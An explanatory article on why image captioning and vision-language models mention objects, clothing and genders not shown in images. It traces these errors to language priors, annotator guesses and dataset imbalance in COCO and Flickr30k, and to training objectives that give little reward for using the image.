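# Language priors in image captioning: why models describe clothing, objects and people that are not in the image

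## How a captioning model turns an image into a sentence

An image captioning model takes an image as input and writes a sentence or a paragraph describing it. Most of its sentences are fluent, but some include details that are not in the image. For a photograph of a man with a banana, a model named UpDn wrote "a man wearing a suit holding a banana", although the man was not wearing a suit. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, print this caption beside the output of their own correction method, "a man in a jacket holding a banana". They attribute the error to the word "man", which makes certain other words more likely regardless of what the man is wearing. How this happens depends on the parts of the model and the order in which they work.

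### Encoder and decoder

Most captioning models from 2015 to 2022 have two parts. An image encoder turns the pixels into lists of numbers called feature vectors. A decoder turns those numbers into words, one at a time.

In *Show and Tell* (2014), Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues took this design from machine translation, where one network reads a sentence in French, for example, and another writes it in English. They replaced the reading network with a convolutional network, which passes small filters over an image to detect edges first and then parts of objects. They had already trained it to sort photographs into categories. Their decoder was an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from each word to the next. It received the image only once, before the first word.

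UpDn, the model behind the banana caption, gives the decoder access to the image at every word. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model, which uses an object detector as its encoder. The detector marks rectangular regions of the photograph and produces a vector of 2,048 numbers for each. The decoder consists of two LSTMs. One gives every region a weight, and the other uses the weighted average of the region vectors to compute a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The weights depend on the whole image and the words written so far, so the unfinished caption affects how much each region counts toward the next word. The detector can also label its regions, but the decoder receives only the vectors, and the vector for a jacket may be close to the vector for a suit.

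### The formula and the language prior

The probability of a whole caption is the product of the probabilities of its words:

p(caption | image) = ∏ₜ p(wordₜ | word₁, …, wordₜ₋₁, image)

The upright bar means "given", and t counts the words from first to last. For the banana photograph, one factor in the product is p("suit" | "a man wearing a", image), the probability of "suit" given the earlier words and the image. Without the image, it becomes p("suit" | "a man wearing a"). This is the language prior, the probability that a model gives a word based only on the surrounding words. Researchers can measure it by running a model on the text alone. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* with sentences that have a gap, such as one about women playing something on a beach. The text favours "volleyball", but the women in the photograph are playing soccer.

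Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining a starting probability with new evidence, shows how the prior and the image share the work:

p(word | earlier words, image) ∝ p(word | earlier words) × p(image | earlier words, word)

The first factor on the right is the language prior. The second, the image likelihood, measures how well the picture fits the word. Lin, Chen and colleagues split the probability of whole captions in the same way in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023). As an invented example, suppose that after "a man wearing a" the prior gives "suit" 0.20 and "jacket" 0.05, and that the picture fits "jacket" three times as well. "Suit" then scores 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 and "jacket" scores 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, so the wrong word scores higher even though the picture fits "jacket" better. If the picture fitted "jacket" five times as well, "jacket" would score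 higher, at 0.25.

A model that weighed the language prior and the evidence from the image perfectly would still sometimes write "suit" when the image contains none, but it would make fewer errors overall than a model with no prior, as long as new photographs resembled those it was trained on. Real models do not weigh the two perfectly. A trained network outputs a single distribution in which both influences are already mixed, rather than multiplying two separate factors. Lin and colleagues found that discounting the prior afterwards could improve the matching of captions to images, even on data from which the models had learned, which suggests that the mixture gives the prior too much weight.

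Grounding is the degree to which a model's words depend on the image it was given. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, measure it by computing the next-word distribution at each step twice, with the image and without it, and taking the distance between the two. Their main distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no word in common. A small distance is often harmless, because a model can predict prepositions and conjunctions from grammar and can complete "Peanut bu" without the image. The measure only shows where the image had little influence, so a person or another program still has to check whether the word matches the image.

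### Training, and the choice of words

Captioning models learn from photographs that people have described. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −log p over the words of the human caption, where p is the probability the model gives each word based on the image and the caption's earlier words. A word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

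The model captions a new image by choosing words based on the probabilities it computes. Greedy search takes the most probable word at every step. Beam search keeps several of the best partial sentences and picks among them at the end, so it can keep a slightly less probable word that leads to a better sentence. Vinyals and colleagues kept 20 partial sentences; keeping only one lowered their BLEU score, which measures overlap with human captions, by about 2 points. With either method, the finished caption doesn't show how close the probabilities were. The word "suit" looks the same whether it was chosen over "jacket" by 0.20 to 0.15 or by a much wider margin, and the model then uses it as context for every later word.

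Most studies of this problem use captions from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft dataset of everyday photographs from the website Flickr. Its makers wanted pictures of several things in their usual surroundings, so they searched for types of scene and for pairs of objects from a list of 80 categories. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid online workers to describe the photographs. The training set has 82,783 images and 413,915 captions, five for nearly every image. Workers were told to write at least eight words, cover the important parts of the scene, and leave out unimportant details, proper names and anything that might have happened before or after the picture. No instruction ruled out guessing at somebody's job or family ties.

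UpDn learned English only from its four hundred thousand training sentences, which are a small sample of the language. Anderson and colleagues started its word representations from random numbers, so whatever the decoder associates with "a man wearing a" comes from the captions. A model trained on so little text can easily overfit, learning patterns in the training examples that do not hold for new images. Vinyals and colleagues attributed many of their training difficulties to overfitting, and noted that the good caption datasets of the time had fewer than 100,000 images. They also tried showing the image to the decoder at every word, but got worse results because the network overfitted to accidental details of the training pictures.

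### Three kinds of error

An object hallucination is an object or person that a caption mentions but that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes an image of a woman talking on a cell phone, whom one model described as sitting on a bench, although there is no bench in the image.

In an attribute hallucination, the model describes something in the image as having a property it lacks. *GLSim* (2025), a paper on detecting such errors, gives the example of a blue car described as "a red car". The suit is an attribute hallucination if clothing counts as a property of the wearer, but a garment could equally count as an object, and classifications differ on such cases.

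An unsupported inference adds something that the picture neither confirms nor rules out. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, call this contextual hallucination and list emotions and ongoing actions among its usual subjects. People make such inferences too. In another collection of human captions, van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, found a photograph of a young woman and a bald man with crossed arms, looking at each other. One caption writer described her as a worker being scolded by her boss. The guess may have been right, but nothing in the photograph shows that, and a model trained on the caption learns the guess along with the description.

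Most errors in recent captions involve objects or attributes. *ZINA* (2025) sorted the errors of three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, into six types. Wrong objects and wrong attributes together made up 61% to 77% of each model's errors, while wrong relations, such as "left" instead of "right", made up 7% to 11%. These percentages don't measure how often captions contain errors.

The type of an error does not reveal its cause. An encoder can mistake a smart jacket for a suit without any influence from language, and a single caption is not enough to identify which part of UpDn caused the error. To investigate such cases, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the earlier words alone, then checked which of them made the same mistake as the captioning model. In one example, theCAPTION was "A plate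 of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image contained no fork. The image model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model ranked "fork" as the most likely last word.

### When the prior helps

A captioner without a language prior could hardly produce a sentence. Lin and colleagues tested models on choosing the right caption for an image from several candidates. In one test, the wrong candidates were scrambled versions of the right one, like "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water", and a language model with no access to the image could often find the right caption. In another test, the wrong candidates were plausible. For a picture of people posing in a kitchen, the prior gave a slightly higher probability to "people are cooking in a kitchen", because people in kitchens are usually cooking. Discounting the prior improved the results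 on this second test.

The prior also determines the word when the image is unclear. If a blurred shape fits "toaster" and "typewriter" equally well, the image likelihoods cancel out and the choice depends on the surrounding words. On a kitchen counter, that choice will usually be correct. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) shows the same mechanism causing errors. The study blurred videos step by step while asking models misleading questions about them, and the models gave a false "yes" more often as the blur increased. The prior is therefore a fault when it overrides evidence that is plain enough, as with the posing people, or when it replaces evidence that the model has not used.

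### From captioning models to vision-language models

Most systems that describe images today are vision-language models. Each connects an image encoder to a large language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. The encoder is now usually a transformer, which divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them as if they were part of the text. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives the same word-by-word formula for these models, with the converted vectors in place of the image.

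The encoder now accounts for a minor share of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, according to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). In an extreme case, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues connected an encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion through a projector of 50 million, and trained only the projector (*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, 2026). In most current models, the encoder and language model are trained together. Without any images, their system correctly answered 42.3% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, where guessing would give 12.2%. With the images, it reached 56.8%. Some questions can be answered from their text, but the figures give an idea of how much such a model can produce from words alone.

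UpDn's prior came from COCO captions, whereas a vision-language model starts with a prior learned from general text, before it has processed any images. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) attributes over-reliance on text patterns to the imbalance between the language model's own training and the much smaller, less varied visual training that follows. LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model, is typical. Sun and colleagues report that its projector was trained on 595,000 image–text pairs, and that this stage was followed by training on 158,000 examples of instructions with answers. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) offers some evidence that the earlier language training affects how much a model uses the image. Models that began from a trained language model gave limited attention to the image while learning to caption, and models that began from scratch relied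 on it more. The paper suggests, only as a plausible explanation, that a strong prior can satisfy part of the captioning objective with weak use of the image.

The language prior has more influence in longer outputs. COCO captions are single sentences, while a vision-language model asked for a detailed description writes paragraphs. Favero and colleagues found that the image's influence on LLaVA's next word shrank as the description grew, and that invented objects were rare near the beginning and more common later. In one of their examples, the image showed a toaster in a kitchen, but the model strongly favoured a fridge. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) measured the same decline with its own score, which fell from 0.39 in the first half of LLaVA's captions to 0.07 in the second, and from 1.13 to 0.41 for the model Shikra. Some decline is natural, because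 a long description may already have covered what the image shows, but the invented objects in later sentences are still errors.

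## What a limited set of captions teaches a model

COCO's 82,783 training photographs have more than 400,000 captions, but that number overstates the dataset's variety, because the five captions of each photograph describe the same people, clothes and furniture. COCO's 80 object categories can form 82,160 different groups of three. Even if every photograph held a different group, the training set would show each group about once, with one choice of person, clothing and place. However, Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018) found in *nocaps* that COCO images contain 2.9 categories on average and that a fifth contain only one.

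The wording of the captions is repetitive too. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) reports that the words "a man in a" appear 2,658 times in the training captions, followed by "suit" in 433 cases. From the text alone, a model would learn to give "suit" a probability of about 0.16 after those words, whatever the photograph showed.

Some habits in how people write captions have little to do with what is in the picture. Of 6,282 captions that mention both a male and a female person, 3,153 use a phrase like "a man and a woman", and only 385 use such a phrase with the woman first. Bhargava then ran a captioning model on 5,000 new photographs. It mentioned both in 95 captions, and 89 of those (94%) contained the phrase with the man first, compared with about half of the captions written by people.

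### Captions repeated word for word

Vinyals and colleagues found that for 80% of new photographs, their model's highest-ranked caption appeared word for word in the training set. When they later reduced the number of partial sentences in the beam search from 20 to 3, the share of captions repeated from the training set fell to 60%, and the captions scored better. The improvement surprised them, because a wider search finds sentences to which the model gives a higher probability, and these should be better if the model is well trained. They concluded that the model had overfitted or that the training objective did not match human judgement.

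A repeated caption can still be correct. "A close up of a plate of food" fits many photographs, and two people might easily both write it. In *Language Models for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015) measured how often captions for 20,244 test photographs also appeared in the training set. Only 4.8% of the human captions did, compared with 60.3% of those from a recurrent model similar to that of Vinyals and colleagues. The recurrent model wrote only about 6,700 different captions for all the photographs.

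Devlin and colleagues also built a system that could only copy captions from the training data. For each new photograph, it found the 90 most similar training photographs, pooled their 450 captions, and chose the one that shared the most wording with the others. They compared it with the recurrent model and with a third system, which first predicted a set of likely words from the image and then arranged them into a sentence.

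| System | Captions also in the training set | BLEU, all test images | BLEU, the fifth least like the training images | BLEU, the fifth most like them | Judged at least as good as a human caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model | 60.3% | 25.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 | 29.0% |
| Word-prediction system | 30.0% | 25.7 | 20.9 | 29.9 | 34.0% |
| Copying | 100% | 26.0 | 18.4 | 33.2 | 27.6% |

Copying had the highest BLEU score overall, although human judges liked it least. The recurrent model scored close to copying in every column except the first. Both did well on photographs that resembled the training set and lost 13 to 15 points on those that did not, while the word-prediction system lost 9. On this dataset, a model could score about as well as its rivals by doing little more than looking up old captions, though these results don't prove that the recurrent model did so.

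Copying also shows how a wrong detail gets into a caption. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, describe the choice of detail as a trade-off between risk and reward, because mentioning a car's colour improves the caption if the colour is right and does considerable damage if it is wrong. The chosen caption tends to be more specific when the similar photographs are alike and more general when they differ. If most of them showed men in suits, the copied caption would probably mention a suit, whatever the man in the new photograph was wearing.

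### How many men, how many women

COCO contains many more men than women, but estimates of the ratio differ. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky had online workers label the apparent gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in COCO's validation images, which its makers collected in the same way as the training images. Of the 15,762 images with these people, 47.4% counted as male and 21.0% as female, or about 2.26 to 1. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) used a set with a ratio of roughly 3 to 1. They took its labels from the captions. An image counted as "man" if at least one caption contained that word and none contained "woman", and the reverse for "woman".

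The two methods treat unclear images differently. The workers could answer "unsure", and 26.6% of the people ended up with that label. A caption-based label needs only one annotator, a paid caption writer, to have written "man". When Zhao and colleagues compared their labels with caption-based ones for 5,413 images, the two agreed on 66.3% and contradicted each other on only 1.4%. The remaining 32.3% had no reliable single gender, for example because the person was too small or because the image showed both men and women. The higher ratio therefore probably comes partly from unclear figures whom annotators called men. This fits Bhargava's impression, from reading the captions, that annotators guess "man" much more often than "woman".

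The imbalance is greater for some groups. In a set of 15,762 images, Zhao and colleagues found 7.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people. Only 226 of the images (1.4%) showed darker-skinned women.

The objects around people are also unevenly distributed. Tang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, report that 90% of COCO's surfboard images show only men. For each object category they calculate a bias ratio:

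bias ratio = count(object, men) / (count(object, men) + count(object, women))

Here count(object, men) is the number of images labelled "men" that contain the object. A ratio of 0.5 means the object appears equally often with men and women, and a higher ratio means it appears more often with men. Across the 80 categories, the mean ratio in the training data was 0.65, and 90% of the objects appeared more often with men.

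Suppose, with invented counts, that a dataset has 3,000 images of men and 1,000 of women, and that umbrellas appear in 120 of the men's images and 80 of the women's. The bias ratio is 120 / (120 + 80) = 0.6, so a model guessing gender from the umbrella alone would do best to guess "man". But umbrellas appear in only 4% of the men's images and in 8% of the women's, so a model has more statistical reason to add an umbrella after writing "woman" than after writing "man". A model trained on this dataset can therefore call a woman with an umbrella a man, and can also add an umbrella that isn't there to a caption about a woman. An object with no connection to gender would have a ratio of 0.75, the proportion of men in this dataset. COCO has about the same proportion of men by the caption-based count, so its mean ratio of 0.65 reflects the larger number of men and does not show that the typical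 object has a special link to them.

Bias is hard to remove by balancing the training data. Burns and colleagues cite an image classifier whose training set showed white and Black people with basketballs about equally often. The classifier still learned to treat the presence of a Black person as a sign of basketball. One explanation is that the set contained far more white people overall, so a larger share of the pictures of Black people showed basketballs. Burns and colleagues concluded that perfectly balancing a dataset would require balancing every possible co-occurrence, which is infeasible. Tang and colleagues took the simpler step of training on equal numbers of images of men and women, which reduced gender bias only a little.

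### Guesses in the captions

Chen and colleagues, who collected the COCO captions, studied how consistently annotators choose words. They assumed that annotators use a word only when the thing it names is in the image, which they called a simplification. The assumption is reasonable for a word like "elephant" but works less well for "man". Burns and colleagues noticed that annotators specify a gender even when the image doesn't show it, for example when describing a snowboarder.

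Bhargava collected more examples from the training captions. Three of the five annotators who described a blurred motorcyclist doing a wheelie wrote "man", and the other two wrote "person". For somebody asleep under a blanket, three wrote "woman" or "girl" and two wrote "child". Neither photograph shows the person's gender, so the annotators who wrote a gendered word must have guessed it from the motorcycle or the bed.

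Sometimes the guesses conflict. Bhargava counted 615 single-person photographs in which some captions call the person male and others female. In 77 of these, four captions described the person as female and one as male. The reverse occurred in 47, even though all five captions agreed on male in more photographs (5,058) than they agreed on female (3,012). If the majority is usually right, annotators mistook women for men more often than men for women. Guesses that all the annotators share are harder to find because they look the same as observations in the captions, and Bhargava did not try to count them.

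A model trained on such captions also learns to guess. Its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the captions. If annotators write "man" for 60% of motorcyclists whose gender is not visible and "person" for the other 40%, the best prediction assigns those same probabilities. Greedy search always selects the most probable word, so the model writes "man" for all of them. The model that Bhargava tested wrote "man" for a motorcyclist whose gender was not visible, and "a little girl" for a small child in a garden.

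Annotators guess at more than gender. In Flickr30k, a collection of over 30,000 photographs with five captions each, van Miltenburg found unwarranted inferences about activities, ethnicity, events, goals, relationships, and status or occupation. Annotators wrote that people sitting in a gym were "watching a game", although any event could have been taking place. They called adults near children their parents, and a man in a workshop a graphics designer. Van Miltenburg drew these categories from reading part of the collection, so they do not indicate how common each kind of inference is.

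Annotators also leave things out systematically. Among the Flickr30k photographs with "baby" in a caption, van Miltenburg counted 504 white babies and 36 Black ones. At least one caption mentioned skin colour or ethnicity for 4 of the Black babies and only 5 of the white ones. The numbers are small, but a model trained on these captions would learn that "baby" without an adjective usually means a white baby.

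Van Miltenburg suggested training on captions from several languages, so that assumptions peculiar to one country would carry less weight. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Dutch and German annotators also called women with infants their mothers, and for one photograph Dutch, German and English annotators all suggested that the woman was a grandmother. Adding captions can reduce the influence of unusual guesses, but it reinforces assumptions that most people share.

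### Why a random test split hides the problem

Researchers usually test a captioning model on photographs from the same collection as the training set, divided at random. This keeps the test photographs out of training, but it gives both sets similar patterns. Suppose a test set has 1,000 surfing photographs, 900 of which show men. A model that writes "man" whenever it detects a surfboard will be right 900 times. A model that uses each surfer's appearance and makes a mistake one time in ten will get about the same score. If the photographs showed 500 men and 500 women instead, the first model would be right only half the time, while the second would still be right about 900 times.

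Tang and colleagues built a balanced test set on this principle from COCO's ordinary test images, with 500 images of each gender and a mean bias ratio of 0.52. The same models named the wrong gender in 7.7% of cases on average in the ordinary test and in 12.1% on the balanced set, so the ordinary test had missed part of the problem.

The reference captions, the human sentences against which a test compares the model's output, come from annotators with the same habits as those who wrote the training captions. If all five reference captions call a rider whose gender is unclear "man", a model that writes "person" loses points. Bhargava noted that this makes it hard to show on COCO's own test data that reducing bias helps, and assembled a separate set of images that went against the usual pairings.

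### Objects that the captions leave out

Agrawal and colleagues designed nocaps ("novel object captioning at scale") to test models on objects that COCO's captions rarely or never mention. Its 15,100 photographs come from Open Images, a dataset with labels for 600 classes of object, and include nearly 400 classes of these rare or unmentioned objects. The researchers grouped the photographs by whether they showed only familiar objects, only new ones, or both. They scored the models' captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption with human captions and gives more weight to rarer phrases.

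On nocaps, UpDn trained only on COCO had CIDEr scores of 74.3 for familiar objects, 56.9 for the mixed photographs and 30.1 for new objects. Human captions scored 80.6, 84.6 and 91.6. On COCO itself, UpDn had scored 116.2 and human captions 85.4. CIDEr scores can't be compared across datasets, but the order within each dataset can, and UpDn went from beating people on COCO to trailing them in all three nocaps groups. The nocaps annotators had some help from a list of the objects in each photograph. In a trial without the list, one annotator described a red panda as a brown rodent.

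When UpDn lacked the right word, it named something else. It described a man in a red hat holding a shotgun in the air as "a man in a red shirt holding a baseball bat", and a dolphin's fin above the water as a bird. A gun looks somewhat like a bat, so the encoder may have contributed to that error.

As a remedy, Agrawal and colleagues added an object detector trained on Open Images and a form of beam search that forces some of the detected names into the caption. They also used word representations from a language model trained on general text. The score on new objects rose from 30.1 to 66.7, while the score on familiar ones changed little, from 74.3 to 76.0. But the man with the shotgun was now "holding a baseball rifle". The search had inserted the detected word, but the decoder still put "baseball" in front of it, as it had learned from COCO. Giving the system the correct object labels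 in place of the detector's raised the scores overall but did not remove the word "baseball". The method also lowered the score on COCO's ordinary photographs from 116.2 to 95.4.

New combinations of familiar objects also cause errors, including hallucinated objects, and nocaps was not designed to isolate these.

### Whether web captions help

A larger dataset reduces overfitting because accidental patterns tend to disappear as a sample grows, but it does not remove patterns that exist in the source itself. If nine out of ten surfing photographs on the web showed men, training on a hundred times as many would only let a model estimate that proportion more precisely.

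Web datasets also contain far more kinds of objects than COCO, which should help models recognise dolphins and shotguns. But their text was seldom written to describe what is visible. The SBU dataset, for example, has a million captions that photo owners wrote when they uploaded pictures to Flickr. An owner may mention a dog's name or what happened later that day, which COCO's annotators were told to leave out. A model trained on such captions learns to add details that no photograph could show. The two kinds of caption differ enough that the COCO-trained model of Vinyals and colleagues scored only 16 on SBU using BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, while a model trained on SBU scored 28.

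Later web datasets filter their text. LAION-400M pairs web images with their alt text, the short descriptions that web authors provide for people who cannot see an image, and keeps only the pairs that a program scores as matching. The *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that the dataset still contains many problematic pairs. This filter can remove text unrelated to the image, but it would probably keep a caption that uses "man" for a snowboarder whose gender is not visible. Captions written by paid annotators can also be offensive. Zhao and colleagues found 1,691 instances of profane language, including racial slurs, in COCO's training captions.

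Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image Text Datasets*, labelled the people in part of Google's Conceptual Captions, another web collection, because large datasets rarely include the information needed to check them for bias. They warned that the problem "may be getting worse" as researchers collect more data with less control. This is a concern rather than a measured trend, but size alone gives no reason to expect the associations between people and objects to weaken. Developers can also replace web text with captions written by language models, which removes many irrelevant remarks but adds those models' priors.

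## Why the training objective gives little reward for looking at the image

Better captions would remove some misleading patterns, but they would not change what training rewards. A captioning model lowers its loss by giving a high probability to the word the annotator wrote, and it can often do so from the earlier words alone. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a model loses by ignoring the image completely. The paper is about mirages, which are confident answers about images the model never received, but the calculation also applies to captions that name the wrong garment.

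### The cost of ignoring the image

Ahmed and colleagues consider a model that answers questions about images. V stands for the image, Q for the question and A for the correct answer. The training loss is again cross-entropy, here the average of −log p(A | Q, V). The argument compares two amounts of uncertainty, which information theory calls entropies:

- H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer for somebody who knows only the question.
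- H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who also sees the image.

The difference, I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V), is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer for somebody who already knows the question. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0.

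By the paper's definition, a model ignores the image if its answer probabilities for a question are the same for every image. The best such model has a loss exactly I(A; V | Q) above the lowest possible loss (Proposition 1).

1. Take one question and one image, and let the correct answers follow a distribution p. If the model outputs a distribution r, its average loss is H(p) + KL(p‖r). The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if r equals p and positive otherwise. The best output is therefore p itself, with loss H(p). Averaging over all questions and images gives H(A | Q, V).
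2. A model that ignores the image has only one output for each question. By the same reasoning, its best output is the distribution of answers to that question across all the images that accompany it. Its loss is H(A | Q).
3. Subtracting the first loss from the second gives I(A; V | Q).

The proof assumes that the network can represent any distribution, and it averages over everything the data source could produce rather than over a finite training set. If every banana in that source were yellow, a model that ignored the image could answer "What colour is the banana?" as well as one that used it.

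Real questions differ widely in how much the image helps to answer them. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on 4,751 questions, with and without the image. For 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. Luck could explain much of this, because five models guessing at random would have reached 70% on the multiple-choice questions, where the actual figure was 61%. On open-ended questions, where guessing rarely works, it was 17.5%. The image raised average accuracy by only 1 percentage point on a set of expert medical questions, but by 77 points on questions about documents. These gains suggest that I(A; V | Q) is small for some kinds of question and large for others, although they are not estimates of it.

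### From answers to the words of a caption

The proof carries over to captions if the next word takes the place of the answer and the earlier words take the place of the question. At each position, the best model that ignores the image then loses

I(wordₜ; image | word₁, …, wordₜ₋₁)

Adding up the average increase in loss from ignoring the image at each word gives the total information that the caption and the image share. For a dataset like COCO, this total must be substantial, because the text before the first noun doesn't indicate whether the photograph shows a man, a pizza or a train. Training therefore strongly rewards a captioning model for using the image at some words, but rewards it much less at words that the preceding text nearly determines.

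In an invented example, the earlier words leave two candidates for a garment, "suit" with probability 0.9 and "jacket" with probability 0.1. The uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. An image that makes the garment clear removes all of this uncertainty, and an unclear image removes less. If one word in ten is like this, the image removes at most 0.05 bits per word on average. The limit is somewhat higher with more candidates. For example, it would be 0.80 bits for the garment word and 0.08 bits per word overall if ten garments shared the remaining 10% equally.

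The effect on the captions is much easier to notice than the effect on the loss. A model that ignores the image when it names the garment always writes "suit", the most likely word, and is wrong one time in ten. If each caption names one garment, a tenth of the captions contain a false statement.

Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, had already pointed out that a captioning model hardly needs the image to predict "of", or "sign" after "a red stop". They built a model with a gate that decides, at each word, how much the decoder draws on the image and how much on a summary of its own memory. The image's share was high for words such as "cat" and low for "of". It was also relatively low for "phone", which names a visible object but usually follows "cell". The gate could not distinguish words that name nothing visible from words for visible things that the text makes predictable.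 Being able to rely less on the image at some words raised the model's score on COCO from 102.9 to 108.5 on CIDEr, the usual measure of caption quality.

Researchers can estimate how much the image helps a model predict each word of a caption. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) does this for 213,677 pairs of images and captions in 30 languages. It compares the probabilities that PaliGemma, a vision-language model, gives each word with those from PaliGemma's language component alone, after that component had trained on the same captions. The image generally helps more with content words than with function words such as "the". Both models are imperfect, so the differences only approximate how much information the image provides about each word.

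One remedy is to change the task so that the text gives less help. *Leveraging per Image-Token Consistency for Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) examines a related form of training, in which a system fills in hidden words of a caption, and finds that the system can recover many of them from the text alone. Its method replaces words that matter to the image with alternatives from a language model, and trains the system to judge whether each word in the sentence matches the image. The replacements fit the sentence, so the system has to check the image. Adding this task to existing training methods improved their results.

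### When the words outweigh the picture

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the words favoured "suit" over "jacket" by 4 to 1, so the picture had to favour "jacket" by more than that to change the choice. Written in odds, the same rule also shows how sure the model is:

final odds = odds from the words × strength of the image evidence

If the language prior favours "suit" over "jacket" by 4 to 1 and the image evidence favours "jacket" by 2 to 1, the final odds are 4 to 2 in favour of "suit", a probability of 67%. If the image evidence favours "jacket" by 8 to 1 instead, the final odds are 8 to 4 in favour of "jacket", which now has a probability of 67%.

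A garment that is small, dark or half hidden may provide evidence of only 2 to 1. A clear photograph can have the same effect if the model uses it poorly. Suppose the picture supports "jacket" over "suit" by 8 to 1, but the encoder's vectors for jackets and suits are so similar that the decoder can extract only 2 to 1. The model still writes "suit". A better photograph would help in the first case, and a better encoder or decoder in the second.

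At 67%, the model would be wrong one time in three. The caption doesn't show this uncertainty because the loss rewards matching the annotators' wording, so the model learns to write "perhaps a suit" only if annotators wrote phrases like that. The uncertainty is still partly visible in the model's word probabilities. *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* (2023) describes a method that learns to estimate, from a captioning model's output, how likely each word is to be correct. Using these estimates reduced the object hallucination rate on COCO by a relative 30%.

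### How good predictions from text can slow visual learning

The objective might also make it harder for a model to learn to use the image at all during training. Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient from each word depends on the error, the gap between 1 and the probability the model gives the correct word. If the preceding text already raises that probability to 0.99, the error is only 0.01, and the visual part of the network learns very little from that word.

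*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for when frequent features of the data slow down the learning of rarer ones. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen with garments, assuming a model that has learned how often "suit" and "jacket" follow the earlier words but has not yet learned anything from the images.

| Share of "suit" after these words | Most that the image can save at this word | Total error over 100 photographs |
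|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 50 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 18 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 2 |

In the middle row, 90 photographs of suits produce an error of 0.1 each and 10 photographs of jackets produce 0.9 each, so each group contributes half of the total error of 18. All of this error can help the model learn a visual cue that separates suits from jackets. A strong prior therefore reduces the error the model can learn from but does not eliminate it. The error disappears only if the decoder also learns to predict the exceptions from text, for example by memorising training captions. Overfitting could therefore make a model use the image even less.

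*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turned the idea into a theorem. In its introductory example, a small network learns to separate two classes of points on a plane. When a slight shift of the points made it possible to separate them with a straight line, the network used only their horizontal position and ignored the vertical one, and longer training did not change this. The theorem considers two features whose learning is linked. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

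dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

which means that strengthening the first feature weakens the response to the second. The proof covers a task with two classes and a linear approximation that suits very wide networks. Experiments in the same paper support the idea in more realistic networks. The suggested remedy penalises large outputs in place of large parameters, and with it the network in the example used both positions. Starvation can also be useful, because it keeps a network from overfitting to minor features as long as new data share the dominant one.

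Ahmed and colleagues apply this idea to vision-language models. They argue that the language component starves the visual component of gradient because it has had so much training on text that it starts near its best performance. This is a plausible conjecture, but neither Proposition 1 nor the theorem on gradient starvation implies it. It is consistent with the earlier finding that models starting from a trained language model gave limited attention to images, though that finding could have other explanations.

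Work on other systems gives this explanation some indirect support. *Modality Competition* (2022) gives a theoretical account of why a network that processes two kinds of input separately and combines them only at the end can do worse than one that uses only the better input. In a simplified model of a robot controller, *SCAP* (2026) shows that early training on a single kind of input can disable the pathway that combines vision and language, and that later training on both cannot restore it. Vision-language models usually combine text and image earlier and are far more complicated, so these results show that such failures are possible, but not that they occur in those models.

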